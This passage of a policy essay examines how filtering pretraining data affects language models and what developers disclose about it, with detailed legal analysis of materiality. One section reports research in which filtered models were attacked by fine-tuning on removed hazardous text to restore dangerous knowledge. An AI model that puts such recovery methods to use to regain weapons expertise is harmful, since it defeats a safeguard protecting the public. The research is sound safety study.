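| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
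| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from patterns associated with toxicity as the model generates text. It also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan data was less toxic and better at predicting text than the strongly steered model trained without it. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on plenty of toxic examples forms a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, so a later adjustment can target it with less damage to everything else.

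These results don't show that toxicity filters are a mistake. The right-hand column is for training data with 10% 4chan posts, but only 2 to 4% of the web pages that Mendu and colleagues examined were Toxic, so a developer who skipped the filter would end up with less toxic text than that. With 5% 4chan posts, preference training brought the score down to 33.9, which is better than the clean model's 38.9, but the improvement is less than half of what it was with 10%. The researchers also added posts to a fairly clean collection instead of filtering a dirty one, and the models with 4chan posts trained on more text in total.

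O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering seems to work for biology and not for toxicity because the two depend on different kinds of learning. Precise scientific facts appear in few documents, and a model that never sees those documents has little to reconstruct the facts from. Being abusive, or going along with a harmful request, takes no special knowledge. They tested another team's filtered models and found that removing toxic and harmful text did not reliably make the models harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They offer this explanation as speculation, and hacking doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it depends on precise knowledge that a model can partly pick up from ordinary code.

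### Whether later training erases the effect

Commercial models go through extensive training after pretraining, and many can search the web. Together, these could plausibly outweigh the filter's effects, which would leave users little reason to care about it. Moonshot's figures give this some support. The released K3.1 Pro scores 47.7 points higher than K3 on the hacking test despite the cuts, which make a difference of only 9.5 points.

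Whether a model regains filtered knowledge depends a lot on what the later training contains. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons, and the models' scores on the hazardous questions didn't change. The same fine-tuning quickly undid a safeguard the team had added after pretraining. So a company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own contracts and emails shouldn't expect the model to regain any missing knowledge of virology.

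O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted better than any the team had protected in other ways, and earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. But the team concedes that 10,000 steps is not very much training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and running it for longer would cost little more.

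They think that good text would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. A hospital with a large archive on infectious disease might therefore restore the knowledge it needs to the model, while someone seeking weapons expertise would struggle to find the text.

How the developer filtered also affects how easily later training can restore the removed knowledge. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had learned the medical material and then undergone "unlearning", a procedure meant to suppress it. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder needed 13 times as much medical text to recover as the unlearned model did. The model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much.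 Larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their original training. Rathi and Radford think a developer could put the removed material back fairly efficiently.

The prompt can also supply facts that a filtered model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models did well. A user whose model searches the web before answering may therefore never notice that the model lacks some facts. But the researchers supplied the right abstract each time, so they didn't find out whether a model that lacks knowledge of a subject could find the right passage by searching.

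Later training sometimes makes the filter's effect larger. In the 4chan experiment, the clean model was less toxic than the other model at first, but more toxic after every treatment in the table. Fine-tuning on example answers left the two models less than two points apart, while preference training left them more than 11 points apart. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on each task before testing it, so the losses they attribute to toxicity filtering remained after further training.

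Rathi and Radford found something similar with refusals. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in other refusals. The model trained with whole documents removed received the same refusal training, but it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, which would have made it close to useless as a product.

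They suspect that refusing is easy to learn when a model only has to separate subjects it has seen from subjects it hasn't. The drawback is that the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would find it hard to teach them to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

Later training does not generally erase the effect of filtering. It comes closest to doing so for individual facts that a search can supply. For the largest models, the question is still open. The *Deep Ignorance* models were not trained as chatbots, and none of these experiments tested pretraining filtering on a model that then went through every step a commercial model goes through before release. Rathi and Radford, whose results improved with model size, warn that the trend could reverse because a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the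 few examples that a filter misses.

### What users can find by testing

Users can find some of these effects themselves. The hospital can ask the model a few hundred infectious-disease questions, and the newspaper can try it on comments that its moderators have already judged. Smaller effects require more testing. If a tester had both versions of Moonshot's model, a 9.5-point gap would be statistically significant by the usual standard after about 100 tasks for each version. Anthropic's 2.9-point gap would require about 2,000 questions for each model.

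But users almost never have both the filtered and unfiltered versions of a model. If the hospital finds that a model is poor at virology, it can't tell whether a filter removed the subject, safety training trained the model to withhold answers, or the model was never much good at it. The cause matters because supplying documents helps a model that lacks the facts, but not one that has them and refuses to use them. Usually only the developer can run the comparison that would identify the cause. Maier calls Moonshot's figures with and without filtering rare, and suggests asking other developers for the same.

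Filtering also has effects that a user wouldn't think to look for. In 2022 OpenAI reported that filtering sexual and violent pictures out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2 had made the model depict women less often. OpenAI could see this because it had an unfiltered model for comparison, and it corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. A designer who asked for a picture of an office and got a room full of men would have had no reason to suspect that a filter for sexual and violent pictures was the cause.

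Quality filters can also have effects users don't expect. Longpre and colleagues found that removing low-quality text improved their models' performance but also made the models produce more toxic text. Documents that scored as highly toxic tended to be of higher quality than the rest, and books were the most toxic source. A buyer who reads "quality filtering" on a model card is unlikely to test the model for toxic output as a result.

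A reasonable test can lead a company to choose the wrong model. Suppose the company compares two untreated models, picks the less toxic one, and then trains it on its own staff's preferences. Based on Li and colleagues' figures, it could end up with the more toxic product. The company would need to know how much toxic text each developer had removed to realize that it should repeat the comparison after its own training.

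## What developers now disclose and what the law asks for

California and the European Union both require developers to publish documents about their training data, and both have a rule that concerns filtering. Developers have mostly responded to these rules with a sentence or two. Neither jurisdiction requires them to publish how much toxic text they removed, which is the figure that company would need.

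### California asks whether developers cleaned the data, and why

California's Civil Code section 3111, passed as bill AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that includes twelve items. For the ninth, which covers filtering, they must state "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets" and "the intended purpose of those efforts" for the system.

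A developer can answer the question about cleaning with a yes whether it removed only duplicate pages or deleted every page containing a swear word. The question about purpose is more useful, because harm filters and quality filters have different purposes, but a developer can answer it without describing what it removed or how. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide, points out that the legislature didn't define "high-level summary" and that officials had issued no guidance on how much detail is enough.

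OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It mentions steps to reduce personal information, but its only other sentence on filtering says that OpenAI uses "a variety of techniques to process our datasets" to improve its models' performance and accuracy. It doesn't list safety as a purpose. OpenAI's European summaries do mention filtering for safety, so someone who read only the California document wouldn't learn that the company filters out harmful text.

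The law firm Perkins Coie quotes a statement of the bill's aims, which include letting people compare competing systems and make up for a system's shortcomings. OpenAI's sentence wouldn't help with either, because it describes every OpenAI model in the same words, and a hospital that needs virology can't use it to find out whether a model has a gap in that subject.

In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston thinks the law requires precision about unimportant matters, such as the date a developer first used a dataset, but not about the steps developers take to filter out dangerous material. Companies have been vague even where the law requires a number. Anthropic wrote that it trains on "billions of tokens", and Johnston estimates that the figure is at least 10,000 times larger. Even so, Johnston thinks Anthropic's document may be the best among its peers. Goodwin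 expects other developers to model their answers on OpenAI's and Anthropic's, though xAI has sued to overturn the law.

### The European template covers only illegal content

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template's section on data processing covers copyright owners' opt-outs from training (3.1), the removal of illegal content (3.2) and, optionally, other information (3.3).

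In section 3.2, developers describe in general terms the measures, such as keyword lists and classifiers, that they took to avoid or remove content illegal under EU law. The template's examples of illegal content are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of protected works. According to the instructions, these measures "do not include data selection practices", such as choosing data to make a model more capable.

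Section 3.2 therefore leaves out lawful content that a developer judged harmful. Filters often remove adult pornography, profanity, ethical hacking tutorials and virology papers, which are generally lawful in Europe. They may also remove hate speech, the worst of which European countries ban while permitting the rest. A harm filter that removes lawful text wouldn't belong in a section on illegal content, even if a developer argued that it isn't a "data selection practice" because the template's only example is about capability.

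Another field arguably does cover such filters. Developers who train on only part of a large public dataset must "indicate the general approach to selecting those parts". A developer whose filter discards half of Common Crawl has trained on only part of it. But "selecting" could also mean choosing which years or languages to use, and elsewhere the template rules out reporting a filtered version as a separate dataset. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists Common Crawl in this field without describing any selection. The Commission could settle the question when it revises the template.

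Readers can't work out from the reported sizes how much a filter removed, either. Developers report the size of the text after filtering by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The middle range is so wide that a developer could delete 99% of a 5-trillion-token collection and still tick the same box.

The European Commission left the details of curation out of the summary to protect trade secrets about "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". But it also wants the summary to help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its data is, so that they can guard against discrimination. A company that knew only that a model was trained on Common Crawl wouldn't know about a loss like the one C4's word list caused in African American English, so it couldn't make up for it.

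### How developers filled in the template

In its summary for GPT-5.5, dated 29 July 2026, OpenAI describes its training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". For illegal content, it lists measures that "may include automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers". Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The word "may" means the sentence would still be true if OpenAI used only one of these methods. OpenAI wrote "N/A" in the optional field.

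Five weeks later, OpenAI used the same sentences word for word in its summary for GPT-6 Astra, though it revised other parts of the document, such as the start of the web crawling period, which changed from around 2018 to March 2013. The filters may not have changed between the two models, but the sentences are general enough that they could have stayed accurate even if the filters had changed a great deal.

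xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) also describes data "curated and filtered for quality and safety". xAI's sentence on the languages in its data is identical to OpenAI's as well. On illegal content, xAI commits itself slightly more firmly, writing that its measures "include filtering, keyword-based rules and model-based classifiers", with no "may". It doesn't mention hash-matching, which is a standard way to find known images of child abuse.

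In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), the Irish group that grades these summaries, criticised xAI for not mentioning child sexual abuse material in this section. OpenAI doesn't mention it there either, and neither company names any other type of illegal content in the section, although the template gives three examples. The companies may well filter for all three, but a reader can't confirm that from what they wrote.

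OpenAI is more specific about piracy. It excludes some websites that repeatedly infringe copyright, using the US Trade Representative's public Notorious Markets list as a signal. It also names its web crawler and describes how the crawler responds to site owners who don't want their pages used for training. OpenAI probably gives this extra detail because the template calls for much of it and copyright owners can sue.

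The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, describes a filter for toxic documents in its section on illegal content. The institute built the filter's classifiers on XLM-Roberta, an openly available multilingual model, and trained them on a public dataset. The summary links to this dataset and to the institute's data preparation code. An outside researcher could use these to study how the filter works.

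Most toxic text is lawful, so the institute has disclosed more than the template asks for. But its answer leaves out the filter's threshold, the share of text removed, and the exemption for educational web pages that the first Apertus models had. That exemption may still apply, because the institute says it applied the same techniques to datasets that it used for both generations. Someone who read only the summary would probably assume that the filter covered everything.

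### Six statements to compare

The table lists six statements from the most generic to the most specific. A statement is more specific the more it names particular things, amounts and methods that could be checked. Two of the statements come from system cards, one for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and the other for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| No. | Developer and document | What the developer wrote | What it says it targeted | Method it names |
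|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI, California summary | It uses "a variety of techniques to process our datasets" | Nothing | None |
| 2 | xAI, EU summary for Grok 4.5 | "Training data was curated and filtered for quality and safety" | Unspecified risks to "safety" | None |
| 3 | Anthropic, system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | It used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" | Duplicates | Deduplication and unidentified classifiers |
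| 4 | OpenAI, EU summary for GPT-5.5 | Measures "may include automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers" | Illegal content | Four possible methods |
| 5 | OpenAI, system card for GPT-5.6 | It used safety classifiers to reduce "harmful or sensitive content" | A broad category with one example, sexual material involving a minor | Unidentified classifiers |
| 6 | Swiss National AI Institute, EU summary for Apertus 1.5 | It removed "toxic documents" with a classifier | Toxicity, as labelled in a public dataset | A classifier whose base model and training data it names |

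Parts of this order are debatable. Statement 4 names more methods than statement 5, but only as possibilities, while in statement 5 OpenAI says it used classifiers for a stated purpose. Statement 2 gives an aim but no method, and statement 3 does nearly the opposite. A buyer worried about lost medical text might find statement 2 slightly more useful than statement 3, because it shows that xAI filtered for safety.

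None of the six statements includes an amount. Developers can publish amounts, as the Blu-WERP team did for its dataset's filters. The six statements come from documents about finished models, where filtering is a small part of a long process, but a percentage would take up no more space than the phrase "a variety of techniques".

Anthropic's notice about how it trains its models has a passage headed "Gathering and filtering training material". The passage covers the kinds of material the company collects and the personal information in it, but it doesn't describe a filter.

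### What developers must tell business customers

The AI Act gives some downstream users a right to information that the public doesn't get. Annex XII requires a developer to provide documentation to companies that intend to build its model into their own AI systems. The documentation must include "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies". Curation includes filtering, and the annex doesn't limit it to illegal content. A company making diagnostic software could therefore cite the annex when asking whether the developer had filtered out virology.

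The annex doesn't specify a level of detail, so it's unclear how full an answer the company would get. A developer could send statement 3 and maintain that it had described its methods. Annex XI, which lists what developers must keep ready for regulators, also covers how a developer selected its data and what it did to detect unsuitable sources and biases. Regulators can therefore ask for details that companies building products would find useful but have no equivalent right to request.

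The transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns these lists into a documentation form with a field for a general description of curation. OpenAI has signed the Code. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the Swiss institute has not, and xAI signed only the chapter on security.

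Developers don't have to publish this documentation, so outsiders can't tell whether it is better than the public summaries. It also doesn't reach everyone who relies on a model. A town council that buys a finished chatbot isn't building its own AI system, so it would have to rely on the chatbot's maker to pass on the information. The Act exempts many open-source developers from providing this documentation, but not from publishing the summary.

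### Rules on content in China and the United States

China fixes the categories of harm in a standard. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024 and which later became a national standard, lists 31 risks in five groups. They include content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's legal rights. Under the 2024 text, developers shouldn't collect data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The text also requires that when inspectors read a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the training data, at least 96% are acceptable.

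A developer that cites this standard gives readers a public list of categories and a limit on how much unacceptable content should remain, which is more than most of the six statements offer. But nothing comparable limits how much harmless text a filter deletes, so a cautious developer has a reason to remove anything doubtful. The state has made the main value choices publicly, but the categories are broad enough for two developers to disagree about which criticism of the government they cover, and each developer decides such questions in private.

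A December 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to buy large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The principles come from a July 2025 executive order. Under the order, developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors have to supply documentation, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card.

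These principles apply to a model's outputs, so filtering political text out of the training data wouldn't automatically violate them, though it could still tilt the model's answers. If a vendor wrote on its card only that the data was "filtered for quality and safety", an official couldn't tell whether the vendor had removed political text, such as the sentence about Democrats and asylum that the guardrails flagged in the 2026 audit. Such a card could apparently still meet the memorandum's minimum requirement for documents.

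### Grades for the public summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues developed AIAL's method for grading the European summaries. An evaluator answers 242 questions about each summary, scoring 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it isn't. The researchers weighted each question from 1 to 25 according to how important they consider it. The evaluator then calculates one percentage for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it). An A+ requires at least 95%, a C+ 60%, a C 50% and a D+ 40%.

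Far more developers publish summaries now than at the start of 2026. In January, Blankvoort and colleagues found only five documents to grade. One was a Microsoft file that they weren't sure was meant as a summary, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab had graded. The lab also listed 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it couldn't find one.

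Only 15 of the 64 earned a B or better for transparency, and most of those came from smaller or more open developers. The table shows the grades for some of the models discussed here.

| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| GPT-5.5 | C+ | D+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | C | D+ |

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) has given a D+ for usefulness to every OpenAI and Anthropic summary it has graded. These grades are weak evidence that the companies' filtering statements are inadequate, because very little of the grade depends on filtering. According to AIAL's *Methodology*, four of the 242 questions are about the removal of illegal content, each with a weight of 15. Three are about the optional field where a developer could describe its filters for lawful text, each with a weight of 1. By comparison,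 four questions about the list of scraped websites have a weight of 25 each.

One of AIAL's questions on illegal content is whether the developer kept "data selection practices" out of that section, so a developer could lose marks for being informative. The Apertus team mentioned its quality classifiers there, and a strict evaluator could mark down its statement for this, even though it is the most specific of the six. AIAL is following the Commission's instructions, and the fault lies with the template, which has no proper place for this information.

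High grades need careful interpretation too. Bria 3.2, an image generator, earned a B+ and an A+, but Blankvoort and colleagues note that Bria trained it only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little information. The researchers also chose the scoring weights themselves, and for the first five documents one of them checked the other's scores instead of grading independently. The grades are good evidence of how well developers complete the template, but little evidence of whether a downstream user could find out what a filter removed.

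### Wider surveys of model documentation

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers had changed the questions and the list of companies, so the fall doesn't prove that any particular developer became more secretive.

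Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which is part of the index, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 on how the company collects data. According to the quoted passage, Anthropic's crawler follows the instructions that website owners leave for such software and doesn't access pages that require a password. The later statement about "deduplication and classification" has no comparable detail, so readers can't tell which pages the classifiers removed.

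Many models have no documentation. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study by Liang and colleagues of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which found that only 44.2% of the models had a model card. Hugging Face hosts many small and experimental models, so the figure doesn't apply to the commercial systems that most people use. The figure is more relevant to fine-tuners, who often start with a model from the site.

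Technical reports are a better source on filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 of them before comparing seven filters. Such research requires developers to describe their filters well enough for others to run them. Outsiders could not rerun the filters behind any of the first five statements in the table, so a developer that writes "filtered for quality and safety" also keeps outsiders from measuring its filter.

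## Materiality: which filtering facts matter to a reader's decision

A developer can't describe every rule in a filtering pipeline, and few readers would want it to. A hospital doesn't need to know that a filter removed placeholder Latin text, but it would want to know if the same filter removed pages about virology. Courts and regulators have faced this problem for decades with companies that sell shares and goods. They ask whether a fact is material, meaning important to a reasonable reader's decision.

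Materiality is a good test for choosing what a developer should have to disclose, because it starts from the decision the reader has to make. Materiality alone doesn't create a duty to disclose. US securities law, for example, lets a company stay silent about a material fact unless another rule requires disclosure.

### The test for investors

The usual American definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and put five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The two companies then sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending that TSC sell all its assets to National. A shareholder sued because the statement omitted several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

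An appeals court had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a "substantial likelihood" that the fact would matter to a reasonable shareholder's vote. Shareholders have to show that a reasonable investor would probably have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information, but they don't have to prove that it would have changed their votes.

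The total mix mattered in the case itself. Because the companies had disclosed the 34% stake, the five nominees and the nominees' jobs at National, the Court wouldn't hold that it was also obviously important that National's president chaired TSC's board. The Court added that the statement would have been misleading as a matter of law if the companies had left out the stake and the nominees. An omitted fact is therefore more likely to be material when a company has disclosed little else.

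The companies had also told shareholders that they would receive a "substantial premium" over the market price. A holder of preferred shares who used the prices printed in the statement would have calculated a premium of 27%. The companies defended the phrase using older prices and a lower valuation, which gave a premium of 19%. The Court left for trial whether the difference was material.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with facts whose importance depends on an uncertain event. Basic Incorporated publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was discussing a merger with another company. That company later offered $46 a share, and investors who had sold after the first denial but before the offer sued. Basic argued that merger talks were immaterial until the two sides agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that cut-off and considered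 both how likely the merger was and how much it would matter to the company. Because a takeover is so important to a small company, talks about one can be material even when they will probably fail.

The Court also separated materiality from secrecy. A company's wish to keep talks confidential may affect whether it has a duty to disclose them, but not whether investors would find them important. Similarly, a developer may have good reasons to keep a filter secret, but the filter matters just as much to a buyer. A false statement also doesn't make a trivial fact material. For example, hardly anyone would have reason to care if a developer wrongly claimed to have removed every page of placeholder Latin text.

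The Court refused to set a numerical cut-off in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx had received reports that its cold remedy Zicam made people lose their sense of smell. It didn't tell investors and argued that the reports couldn't be material because they were too few to be statistically significant. All nine justices disagreed, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. Zicam nasal sprays made up 70% of the company's product revenues, as the law firm Davis Polk notes in *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule*, so even a modest chance of a real link threatened the whole business.

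Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test*, another law firm's summary, says courts should instead consider the source, content and context of such reports. The ruling doesn't require drug makers to disclose every report they receive. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Limited adverse-event reports can be relevant to investors, says Supreme Court* (2011) quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the opinion, making that point.

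A percentage cut-off would work badly for filters too. One version of the biological-weapons filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than 1% of documents, but an infectious-disease hospital would want to know about it. Deduplication removed more than half of Dolma's web documents, and most users could ignore that.

### The tests for buyers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US law against deceptive selling. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) treats a claim or omission as material if it is "likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision" about a product. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC judges the claim as a reasonable member of that group would. For example, it would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

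The FTC presumes that some information is material, including express claims and anything that significantly involves health or safety. It also presumes materiality when a seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the omitted information to evaluate the product. In other cases it may ask for evidence, such as a reliable survey or proof that people pay more for a product with the feature. It doesn't consider whether consumers' preferences are justified. By the same logic, a real difference between two products is immaterial if it is unlikely to affect anyone's choice.

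Outside consumer and securities law, American courts often turn to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of common law. Under section 538, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a fact is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do. It is also material if the speaker knows, or has reason to know, that the particular recipient attaches importance to it, even though a reasonable person wouldn't. The fact doesn't have to concern money; the FTC quotes the Institute's comment that ordinary people care about many "more-or-less sentimental considerations".

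In European consumer law, *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) defines a transactional decision as any decision by a consumer about "whether, how and on what terms to purchase" a product, pay for it, keep it or dispose of it. The consolidated text of September 2026 keeps that definition (European Union, 2026). In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice read it broadly enough to include the decision to enter a shop. But a practice counts as misleading only if it is likely to cause a decision that the consumer "would not have taken otherwise", which is a closer link to the outcome than American investors have to show.

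| Test | Whom it protects | The decision | What makes a fact material |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Investors | Voting, or buying and selling shares | A reasonable investor would probably consider it important |
| FTC deception policy | Consumers | Choosing or using a product | It is likely to affect the choice or conduct |
| Restatement, section 538 | People who receive a statement in a transaction | How to act in the transaction | A reasonable person would care, or the speaker has reason to know that this recipient does |
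| EU consumer directive | Consumers | Whether and how to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product | Getting it wrong is likely to lead to a different decision |

The Restatement fits most downstream users best, because many of them are businesses. The EU directive covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so a clinic that licenses a model to build a chatbot couldn't rely on it. It also excludes commercial communication that mainly serves other purposes, such as annual reports for investors. A developer could argue that this excludes system cards too, because it writes them mainly for safety researchers.

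### Who the reader is and what they are deciding

A reasonable downstream user is competent in their own field but doesn't know how a particular developer filters data. Staff at a sexual-health service know what teenagers ask and what harm a wrong answer can do, but they may never have heard of a blocklist. A developer writing only for machine-learning engineers can leave more for them to infer. If it gives the same document to a town council, it has to consider what councillors would understand.

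A buyer who can compare insurance quotes can probably understand that a filter deleted one page in twelve, though developers might say that removal rates would only confuse people. Basic's supporters made a similar argument, that news of tentative merger talks would give investors false hope. The Court replied, borrowing a lower court's phrase, that this "assumes that investors are nitwits".

Besides choosing a model, downstream users decide what to test, whether to add documents of their own, whether to fine-tune, and whether to keep a model when its developer releases a new version. European law covers decisions about keeping a product, which several of these resemble. The FTC also recognises that information can be material to how people use something they have already bought, citing a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting oil filters. A filtering fact can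 therefore be material even if it wouldn't change which model the user picks. If virology had been filtered out of every available model's training data, a hospital might still choose the same model and supply its own virology papers.

The total mix for a downstream user includes the developer's other documents, public test scores, independent research and the user's own trials. If a developer had published its word list and filtering code, leaving the details out of the model card would matter less, much as it mattered less in *TSC* that National's president chaired TSC's board once the 34% stake was disclosed. Most developers publish much less. General test scores rarely cover advice on contraception, and a user's own trials can reveal a weakness but not its cause. Users can easily discover some facts themselves, such as whether a model can write Spanish, so a developer adds little by stating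 them.

### One word list and three users

Suppose a developer deleted every web page that contained any word from a list of sexual terms and slurs, and that this removed 8% of its documents. In its model card, the developer describes the filter only with the sentence "we filtered harmful content." Readers would not learn from this that one listed word was enough to delete a whole page, whatever the page was about.

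Three organisations might each plan to spend $200,000 on a product using the model. The first, a sexual-health service, wants a chatbot to answer teenagers' questions, but the filter probably deleted a lot of sex education. The second, a firm that detects hate speech, needs a model that can recognise slurs and tell an attack from a friendly or reclaimed use, but the filter removed both kinds of page. In earlier experiments, removing toxic text also made models worse at spotting toxicity. The third is buying a coding assistant for its programmers. The filter probably removed some programming pages that contained a listed word, but plenty of others would have taught the model the same things.

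Invented numbers can illustrate the comparison in *Basic*. The probability is the chance that the filter caused a weakness serious enough to affect the product. The magnitude is the extra cost of discovering that weakness after launch instead of before.

| User | Chance of a serious weakness | Extra cost if discovered after launch | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-health service | 30% | $80,000 | $24,000 |
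| Hate-speech detection firm | 25% | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Buyer of a coding assistant | 1% | $5,000 | $50 |

Suppose a test for this weakness costs $5,000 and reliably finds it. The sexual-health service and the hate-speech firm would both gain by running it, but the coding buyer would waste nearly all of the $5,000. The word list is material to the first two because it would give them good reason to act differently, but it is not material to the coding buyer.

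The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. The health service would gain from the test as long as its chance of a serious weakness stayed above about 6%. The coding buyer wouldn't break even on the test unless both the chance and the cost were ten times higher.

The health service could run the test without knowing about the word list, but it would first have to think of doing so. A model might have gaps in any of fifty subjects that matter to the service, and testing all fifty at $5,000 each would cost more than the entire project. The disclosure is valuable because the service can use it to choose which subjects to test.

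This calculation simplifies the law. The Court in *Basic* wrote of "balancing" probability and magnitude, and it quoted advice against turning materiality into a numerical formula. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)* describes the balancing as multiplication. The uncertain event in *Basic* was also in the future, whereas here the developer has already filtered the data and the uncertainty is about how that affected the product. *Matrixx* is closer in this respect, because Zicam was already on sale and the question was whether it had caused the harm.

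The dollar figures also leave out the harm to a teenager who gets bad advice about emergency contraception. A developer following the FTC's approach wouldn't need the table for the health service, because the FTC presumes that information significantly involving health is material.

If a developer removed material on software flaws from its training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a company that uses the model to check its own code for weaknesses would have more reason to worry than a health service would. Whether a fact about filtering is material depends on the reader, so a developer can't sort its filters into important and unimportant ones without considering who uses the model.

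Whether a filtering fact is material is also a separate question from whether it reflects a value choice. If a bug deleted half the pages about contraception, that would be material to the health service even though nobody had made a value choice. A rule that removes some communities' casual writing might be a value choice and still make no difference to most products. Disclosure is most useful when a value choice is also material, as with the word list, because the user needs the fact and can't work it out from the developer's stated aim. Another developer with the same aim might have done the opposite.

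### Users who want different things

Investors mostly want their shares to be worth more, so a court can picture a single reasonable shareholder. Users of a general-purpose model have no such common aim. If one customer in 200 builds tools for sexual health, the average customer would find the word list unimportant, and a developer could use that to justify not disclosing it.

The FTC deals with much of this problem by judging a claim according to the group the seller is addressing. The second route in section 538 helps with unusual users. For example, a developer that knows a customer is building a sexual-health chatbot has reason to know that the customer cares about missing medical text, even if others don't.

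Courts have long protected unusual preferences. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor won bridge-repair contracts in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The repairs met the agreed standard, but the Court upheld the fraud convictions because fraud doesn't require a financial loss. It cited an 1840 case from Maine in which a man sold a horse by pretending it was a particular horse called the Charley. The seller claimed his horse was just as good, but the buyer had wanted the Charley. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a Yankees fan tricked into buying Mets tickets, according to Law360's *High court ruling bucks trend of narrowing fraud theories* (2025).

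But the law doesn't protect every preference. In *Escobar*, the U.S. Supreme Court discussed a government contract for health services that also requires American-made staplers. A clinic that used foreign staplers wouldn't automatically commit fraud by failing to mention it. If the government routinely paid despite knowing about the staplers, that would be strong evidence that they were immaterial. Similarly, if firms working on hate speech kept buying a model after learning about its word list, and didn't change how they tested or used it, the list probably wasn't material to them.

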